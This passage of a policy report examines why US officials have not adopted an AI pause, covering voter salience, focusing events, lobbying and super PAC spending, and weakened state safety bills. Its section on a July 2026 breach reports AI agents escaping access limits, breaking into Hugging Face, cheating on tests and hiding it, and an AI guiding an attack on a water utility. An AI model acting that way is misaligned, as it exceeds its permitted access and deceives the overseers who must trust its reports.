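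Neither party has such a lead on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their party on the issue, according to Ortutay and Sanders. In July 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a slight Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll in September, while Navigator Research found a slight Democratic one in October.

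These figures give party strategists little reason to spend money on making AI a bigger issue, since the extra attention might help the other side. Although 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, less than a quarter trusted Democrats more. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but did not think Democrats would do better.

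A party can claim an issue that no party owns, and some Democrats tried to claim data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes the hard-line positions on data centres that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had in their platforms. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly Republican. For them, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty, which is how an official who supports data centres can stay in office in a state where most voters oppose them.

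### Bills, jobs and children

The AI concerns that matter most to voters are rarely the ones that motivate proposals for a pause. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent said higher electricity bills and 15 per cent said harm from AI. Early in the campaign, Eurasia Group analyst Noah Daponte-Smith predicted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* that AI would be "background music", amplifying anxiety about the economy, which is close to what happened.

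In AP-NORC's September poll, about as many adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. But when people raise their own concerns about AI, jobs come up more. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*, but said there was nothing he could do about that. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, said in a Newsweek discussion that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting.

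Campaigners had studied this difference before the election. Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue openly for mobilising the public against AI risks, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk (the chance that AI destroys humanity) had the least, in every demographic group. They also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

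Three psychological reasons may explain the weak response to warnings of existential risk. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Online search data fit this last reason. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 pause letter, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to AI.

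The message test is better evidence than the psychological research, most of which is about other topics. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also an awkward exception to that research because it did affect opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience could draw on Hiroshima and living memories of the Second World War. But even a good message test measures how people react to a message, and gives little indication of whether they will remember it when they vote a year later.

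Supporters of a pause face a harder problem once people have mobilised. A worker who fears unemployment may be content with retraining or rules on layoffs, and a parent may be content with age limits on chatbots. None of these measures slows the training of frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to create demand for broader regulation, but they did not test this, and there was little sign of it in the 2026 campaign, when voters angry about electricity bills mostly asked for fewer data centres.

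### Whether more attention would bring better policy

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that people who want good AI policy should often keep it away from voters' attention. He reasons that AI's effects are hard to see, because its benefits spread thinly through the economy and its worst risks may give no clear warning. He therefore expects the public to connect AI with whatever it already resents, and to blame AI for rising unemployment whether or not AI caused it. Politicians will then fit AI into their existing causes, and the result will depend more on the state of the economy than on the merits of a proposal. Leicht concludes that AI policy becomes more volatile when AI is prominent in politics.

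He thinks public attention is necessary to pass redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, and useful for blocking policies. Congress twice tried to bar states from regulating AI, and a loose coalition ranging from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction defeated both attempts without agreeing on anything else. He thinks frontier safety rules and international treaties need precision, because a badly designed rule can do more harm than none. He considers a popular movement for a pause "doomed to fail" and prefers quiet compromise among specialists.

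Culpepper's objection is that business usually wins when an issue gets little public attention. Leicht accepts that supporters of regulation are rational to seek attention if companies spend heavily to block every rule. But he argues that AI differs from tobacco because the groups seeking AI regulation have money, good ideas and contacts in Washington. He expects the threat of public anger to push companies into a deal before that anger arrives. To the objection that this keeps voters out, he replies that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let the public judge their record.

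Events in 2026 support his account of how attention works better than they support his remedy. Voters did fold AI into a general grievance about prices. But the specialists had most of the year to reach a compromise on frontier models, and could see that a hostile public would soon get involved, and the result was September's voluntary commitments. His argument is also weaker against a pause than against detailed safety rules, because a pause stops something and needs less precision. But a pause needs a new federal law, which must get past every veto point, while the coalition that beat the ban on state rules had to hold only one.

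### After the election

AI became an election issue in 2026, mainly because of data centres. Hardly anyone voted on AI training itself, and this low salience still explains a good deal of the inaction on frontier models. When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many voters clearly wanted something done about AI, but they had voted on other issues. For the same reason, officials can refuse mandatory safety rules at little electoral risk even when 77 per cent call regulation urgent.

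The Congress elected in November will provide a better test of this explanation from January 2027, when it first sits. Its members have seen a quarter of voters call data centres crucial, so if low salience was the main obstacle, federal limits on data centres should advance faster than limits on training.

Because AI weighs little in voters' choices, officials risk few votes by refusing a pause, but that doesn't give them a reason to refuse. Few voters were thinking about frontier models when the administration barred two of Anthropic's in June, so officials can restrain a company without pressure from voters if they see a danger themselves. Their beliefs about the risk, and the other interests that have their attention while voters are focused on other issues, must be part of why they have not gone further.

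## Warning events in 2026 and the absence of a disaster

Officials would find it harder to refuse an AI pause after a disaster. More people would base their votes on AI, and officials who had doubted the danger might change their minds. Several alarming events took place in the second half of 2026, but none did harm that ordinary people could see. The American government responded with investigations and voluntary promises.

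### What makes an event change policy

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm that pushes a neglected problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

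Birkland's theory explains what governments discuss better than it explains which laws they pass. Passing a law usually requires someone to blame and a remedy to adopt. Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people demand government action when they trace a harm to somebody's choices rather than to bad luck. Kingdon found that advocates often prepare a proposal long in advance, then wait for a problem to attach it to.

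The thalidomide scandal met all these conditions. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Most Americans learned of the near miss from a *Washington Post* article on 15 July 1962. On 10 October President John F. Kennedy signed a law that required companies to prove a drug was effective, as well as safe, before selling it.

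Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and by June 1962 his bill was in trouble in committee. The thalidomide scandal saved the bill, although the new law did not closely match the problem. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the existing safety law, and the new law's main addition was a requirement that drugs be proven effective. Congress also left out the price measures that Kefauver had started with.

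Germany's nuclear exit is closer to an AI pause. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. It suspended the extension on 14 March and ordered the oldest reactors offline for a three-month safety review. On 30 June the German parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

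Germany turned a temporary halt into a ban in under four months, without an accident of its own. Conditions there already favored a ban. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and a large anti-nuclear movement had campaigned since the 1970s. Merkel's party also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, and it lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. After Fukushima, France kept its reactors and Britain went on planning new ones.

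### From the July breach to the call for a slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity problems. Some got past the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the tests, which the agents then spent days trying to hide (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

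OpenAI disclosed the breach the same month. By 23 July the White House was monitoring it, Revell reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet.

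Most of the political reaction came in September, after OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on the breach. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, responded that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent.

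By 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he demanded the company's internal communications by 1 October and cited the posts by Coxon and Hubinger in his letter. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). The article also notes that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and making it safer, and that Congress did little in response.

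In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited the breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

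Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting training. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the risks from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks.

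Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also agreed. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, went further and called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

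Trump refused on 13 September, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told people not to panic and promised "one big meeting" with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted immediate action to slow development and criticised Republican leaders for letting members return to their districts in late September. Neither Johnson nor Jeffries set out concrete steps for Congress.

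### The White House meeting and what followed

Johnson got his meeting on 29 September. Trump had dined privately with Amodei shortly before, as CBS News reported in *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), but Trump's public position had not softened. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and on the day of the meeting he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

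The meeting produced the voluntary accord that six companies signed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already doing some of what they promised or had promised it before. According to the text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign. Kumar (2026), in *Trump’s AI summit*, notes that the signatories also agreed to prevent their systems from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which closely matches what had gone wrong in July. The accord did not address the pace of development, Amodei's main concern.

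Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on the breach the next day, after Trump had settled on a response. Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Hawley also favoured making companies pay for the damage. The senators disagreed about whether slowing down would help China.

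The administration's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models.

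On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met the accord's signatories and set dates for carrying out their promises. Stan reports that each company is to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Part of the work again involves stopping models from entering systems in unexpected ways. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the group also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about the security of cryptography and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

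The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, a step the government had not required. Altman said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. Such restraint may make a government order look less necessary.

### How the 2026 events compare

The table compares the 2026 events with thalidomide and Fukushima.

| Event | Harm people could see | Victims | Who was to blame | Remedy on hand | Result |
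|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Severe malformations | Babies, mostly outside the US | The drug's makers | Kefauver's bill | US drug law within three months of the *Post* article |
| Fukushima | Meltdowns and mass evacuation | Residents near the plant | The operator and its regulators | Germany's 2002 phase-out law | German exit vote within four months |
| Hugging Face breach | Very little | One company | OpenAI, though its agents acted without orders | Several competing proposals | Investigation, hearing, voluntary accord |
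| Coxon's warnings | None yet | Everyone, in a forecast | The AI companies | International rules and self-regulation | More pressure on OpenAI |
| Company heads' call | None yet | Everyone, in a forecast | The companies making the call | A slowdown without a halt | Trump's refusal, then the accord |

The events got AI safety onto the agenda. Within about ten weeks of the breach's disclosure, a senator had opened an investigation, the president had met the companies and a Senate subcommittee had heard evidence. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that show worse harm is possible. But OpenAI was the first to explain the breach, and the public learned the details over two months from technical reports and testimony. Senator Andy Kim also warned that companies may never disclose many such incidents.

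The biggest difference from thalidomide is that nobody was hurt. Amodei conceded that people could easily dismiss the breach for this reason and because it did minimal economic damage. The lawsuit that followed is also a weak political story because there was no injured person for newspapers to photograph or senators to call as a witness. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September for an order against further unauthorised access and did not ask for damages.

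An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had taken the simple step of changing its default passwords. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators that an AI system had guided the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment. If the attack had cut off a city's water, it would have been much easier to explain to voters than a break-in at a platform most of them have never heard of.

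Blame was also less clear than it first appeared. OpenAI ran the test, but its agents chose the target, and Ohm pointed out that criminal laws usually depend on proving a person's intent. Coxon and the company heads were warning about a whole industry, which the heads themselves were running. David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's advisory council on science and technology, exploited this by telling the heads they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Competitive pressure makes that harder than he implied, but his reply is effective against people who want the government to restrain them.

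Even if the events had moved Trump, they might not have led to a pause. Amodei had ruled out a halt, Hawley focused on liability, and Hobbhahn focused on evaluation and monitoring. Khanna wanted a pause on one kind of AI, and the Sanders-Casar bill would go further, but the best-known warnings came with proposals for milder measures.

### Whether a disaster would bring a pause

American school shootings are a clear reason to doubt that a disaster would settle the debate over an AI pause. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The harm was highly visible, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Four months later, an amendment to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and online won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster.

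About a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a narrow gun law. It tightened background checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programmes, but did not require checks on every sale. Despite the public horror, opponents could still block a bill at every stage where they could before, and legislators passed only what a few opponents of gun control would accept.

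A quick response can also be a bad one. A month after Sandy Hook, New York passed a gun law that limited magazines to seven rounds. Manufacturers hardly made magazines of that size, and legislators had to suspend the ban on selling larger ones before it took effect. In Britain, Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act by July 1991 after a series of attacks, including one that May in which a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl. The act banned four types of dog, but hospital admissions for dog bites in England later rose. Kefauver's drug law also passed quickly, but Congress had already held hearings on the industry for more than two years.

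Some features of AI politics make an AI disaster more likely to change policy than a school shooting is. Neither party is identified with the issue, so fewer legislators have a fixed position to defend, and the heads of several leading companies have already asked for a slowdown. The executive branch can also act without the Senate, as it did when it barred two of Anthropic's models in June. That action is evidence that governments sometimes restrain AI before people get hurt.

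The restrictions officials chose would probably depend on the kind of disaster. If criminals used an existing model to shut down hospitals, a pause on training new models would not take that model away from them, so Congress would be more likely to pass rules on cybersecurity, access or liability. The accord already follows this pattern, since its most specific promise is aimed at the July breach. A disaster in which agents escaped their developers' control during training would make a much stronger case for a pause.

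The effect of a disaster would also depend on which safeguards were in place. Voters prefer guardrails to a ban, so a disaster in an unregulated industry would give them reason to ask for guardrails first. If the disaster happened at a company whose controls an auditor had just approved, they would have less reason to believe that guardrails were enough.

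## Lobbying and campaign money

Few people vote on AI and no disaster has forced the issue, so officials hear about it mostly from lobbyists. In the first three months of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 federal lobbyists between them, more than one for every two members of Congress. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* takes the count from filings reviewed by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. An AI pause would hurt these companies' business more than most other AI policies under discussion, and they can afford to resist one, but it is harder to show that their resistance is why there is no pause.

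### From money to policy

Campaign donations can help donors get meetings with senior officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members who had donated to campaigns, but told only some offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when their offices had been told.

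Lobbyists also give busy legislative offices research and draft text. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that this help goes mostly to legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, and lets them do more for the shared cause. In 2013 the New York Times found that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House committee's bill on bank derivatives. AI companies are well placed to do the same, because officials already rely on them to explain the technology.

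AI groups can also threaten legislators with campaign spending. They copied their method from Fairshake, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked a few opponents and supported allies in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of such groups' leverage in Congress to legislators' fear of them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) credits Fairshake's 2024 campaign with the passage of a federal law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Trump also supported that law, so the spending may have been only part of the reason it passed.

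Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a group allied with the AI industry and backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned a similar system of rewards. The group would score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and whom to oppose.

Money may matter most before a bill reaches a vote. Hall and Frank Wayman found in *Buying Time* (1990) that contributions were a better predictor of how hard members of three House committees worked on a bill than of how they voted. If a committee chair never schedules a bill, members cast no vote that an opponent could cite in an advertisement. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and none of those on frontier safety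 has become law. Most bills on any subject fail to become law, so the count alone is weak evidence that lobbying was responsible.

### Why the effect is hard to prove

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The title refers to the puzzle that companies spend far less than they would if money reliably bought policy. The puzzle also applies to AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion but together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

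Donors usually give to people who already agree with them, so a link between money and votes does not show whether the money or the agreement came first. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act, received almost $1 million in support from a super PAC that favours regulation. The money may have encouraged her to take up the issue, or the PAC may have backed her because she was already interested in it. A study of votes also misses any influence that kept a bill from reaching a vote.

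For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying Washington. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, partly because rich organisations were usually on both sides. On most issues, policy had not changed after four years, so groups that wanted no change, as opponents of an AI pause do, started with a large advantage.

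*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for limits on election spending, goes well beyond this evidence when it concludes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". A more defensible view is that money helps most in gaining access, shaping details and protecting existing policy. A company that wants to prevent a pause needs little more than that, because governments have not adopted one.

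### Federal lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending from a year earlier to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The two companies each reported about $3 million for all of 2025. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years.

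Meta spends more on lobbying than any other big technology company. It reported about $26 million for 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.99 million, compared with $1.25 million for Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). It again spent the most in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

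POGO calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than Stan's for the same companies, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series.

The government's resistance to AI regulation has, if anything, eased as lobbying spending has grown. If lobbying had caused its refusal, resistance should have grown too. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were spending little, and the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024. By late 2026, when spending was at a record, the administration had adopted voluntary testing and members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Federal lobbying by the newer AI companies therefore cannot explain a policy that came before most of it. Lobbying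 may still have an effect, since companies spend more when they expect rules that could hurt them.

AI companies and executives were among the donors who gave millions of dollars to Trump's inaugural committee after the 2024 election, according to Campaign Legal Center. The gifts may have improved their access to him, but he had already promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

### The super PACs

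Two networks did most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

The table's figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The spending figure for Public First adds the totals for its Democratic and Republican arms in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Its fundraising figure is the group's own, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Meta's budget comes from The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, and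 its spending comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker last updated in June.

| Network | Largest known donors | Raised | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | $80.8 million in federal filings | $37.6 million in 50 races |
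| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million | $80 million by June, by its own count | $26.4 million by 1 December |
| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65 million | $1.9 million by June |

These totals are imprecise. Leading the Future says it has raised more than $125 million, but an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center accuses the network's two main spending arms of hiding their payments behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave its $20 million on condition that Public First not use it for elections, but the gift could still have freed other donors' money for that purpose.

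Neither network campaigned for a pause. According to CNBC, both accept some guardrails and mainly disagree about state laws. Public First's Brad Carson told CNBC that a federal standard could reasonably replace state laws if it were comprehensive. Big donors were therefore funding a dispute over how strict safety rules should be, and a candidate who wanted a pause could expect little help from either side.

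### Who won in 2026

By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. These records are weak evidence of the power of money, because both groups could choose people who were likely to win anyway. Fairshake also backed likely winners, on a larger scale. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

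Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, was the only candidate Public First backed who lost. He was also the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to oppose. According to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against him in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, while Public First spent $15.03 million to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

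The industry's most expensive attack replaced one supporter of regulation with another, and the side that spent more lost. The attack may still have warned other legislators, who would rather not have to raise $15 million to survive one. But Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the attacks "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which a company that relies on voters paying little attention to AI would not want.

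The networks then spent little on close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent the most in such a race on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, and she lost on 3 November to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost.

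Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also helped Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

These defeats do not prove that voters were punishing AI money. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, many of whom would probably have lost even without its help. The defeats still weaken the threat, because legislators have now watched well-funded groups lose repeatedly in races they could not pick in advance.

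State elections went better for the industry. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races for the California legislature, and that at least nine Democrats they supported won. Most of these victories were in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). Choosing which Democrat holds a safe seat can matter more than trying to flip one, because the winner may vote on AI bills for years.

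Voters heard little about AI from any of these groups. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* says most of the advertising was about health care, living costs and corruption, and Particle News' *AI-backed PACs flood 2026 primaries with cash* adds immigration and Trump. Advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company with immigration enforcement contracts, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future. The networks evidently did not expect their views on AI to win votes. But legislators who knew who had paid for the advertisements could learn from them that opposing the networks on AI might cost them their seats.

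### What three state bills lost

Companies' influence is easier to see in the text of state bills than in election results. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to a pause than any other bill an American legislature has passed. An early version would have barred developers of the largest models from beginning training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained.

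Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed in August. They also dropped a planned state regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue over unsafe practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for this last change in a public letter, and afterwards wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed even the weaker version, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

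Wiener returned with SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill never required them to hold back a dangerous model. In September 2025, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul would not sign it until legislators agreed to weaken it. The changes removed the ban and, CNBC reports, cut companies' reporting duties, reduced the penalties, and brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the final law but still spent $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

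| Bill | Stronger version | Final version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No training while an unreasonable risk remained; a new regulator; lawsuits over unsafe practices before harm | A duty to be able to shut a model down; no release if the risk was unreasonable | Veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | Safety plans and incident reports; fines of up to $1 million | Law, September 2025 |
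| RAISE Act | No release if the risk was unreasonable; fines of up to $30 million | Safety plans and incident reports; fines of up to $3 million | Law, December 2025 |

In each state, the measures that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model were dropped, and a disclosure law passed. This is strong evidence that legislators and governors accommodated the industry, but it does not prove that money was the reason. Newsom and Hochul also had reason to worry about driving away a large employer, and academics as well as companies opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, which wanted a law, requested some of the cuts.

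The bills also show that lobbying does not always prevent regulation. California and New York passed safety laws even though they host much of the industry, and California's was the first. Congress, which companies also lobbied, passed none.

### When company heads asked for a slowdown

In September 2026, Trump refused the company heads' request for restraint, which is an unusual test of the lobbying explanation. If officials had been refusing restraint simply to please these companies, the request should have made them more open to restraint.

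Lobbying may never have been decisive. Trump had promised to loosen oversight before most of the money arrived, and he may have disbelieved the warnings. But the request is a weak test of lobbying's influence. It came without a bill, and supporters of policy change usually need far more effort than defenders of the status quo. A few days of public appeals could fail even if years of well-funded opposition had helped to prevent regulation.

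Alternatively, the rest of the industry may have kept up the opposition. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that Trump's allies among Silicon Valley's venture capitalists saw the warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to secure rules that would protect them from competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, had given Leading the Future $50 million. Sacks, who told the company heads to slow themselves down, is also a venture capitalist. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not among the executives who called for a slowdown, and Meta outspent every other big technology company on lobbying that quarter.

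Nvidia has a clear interest in opposing a pause or a cap on training compute, because either would reduce demand for its chips. But there is less public evidence that it lobbied against a slowdown in September than there is that investors close to Trump argued against one.

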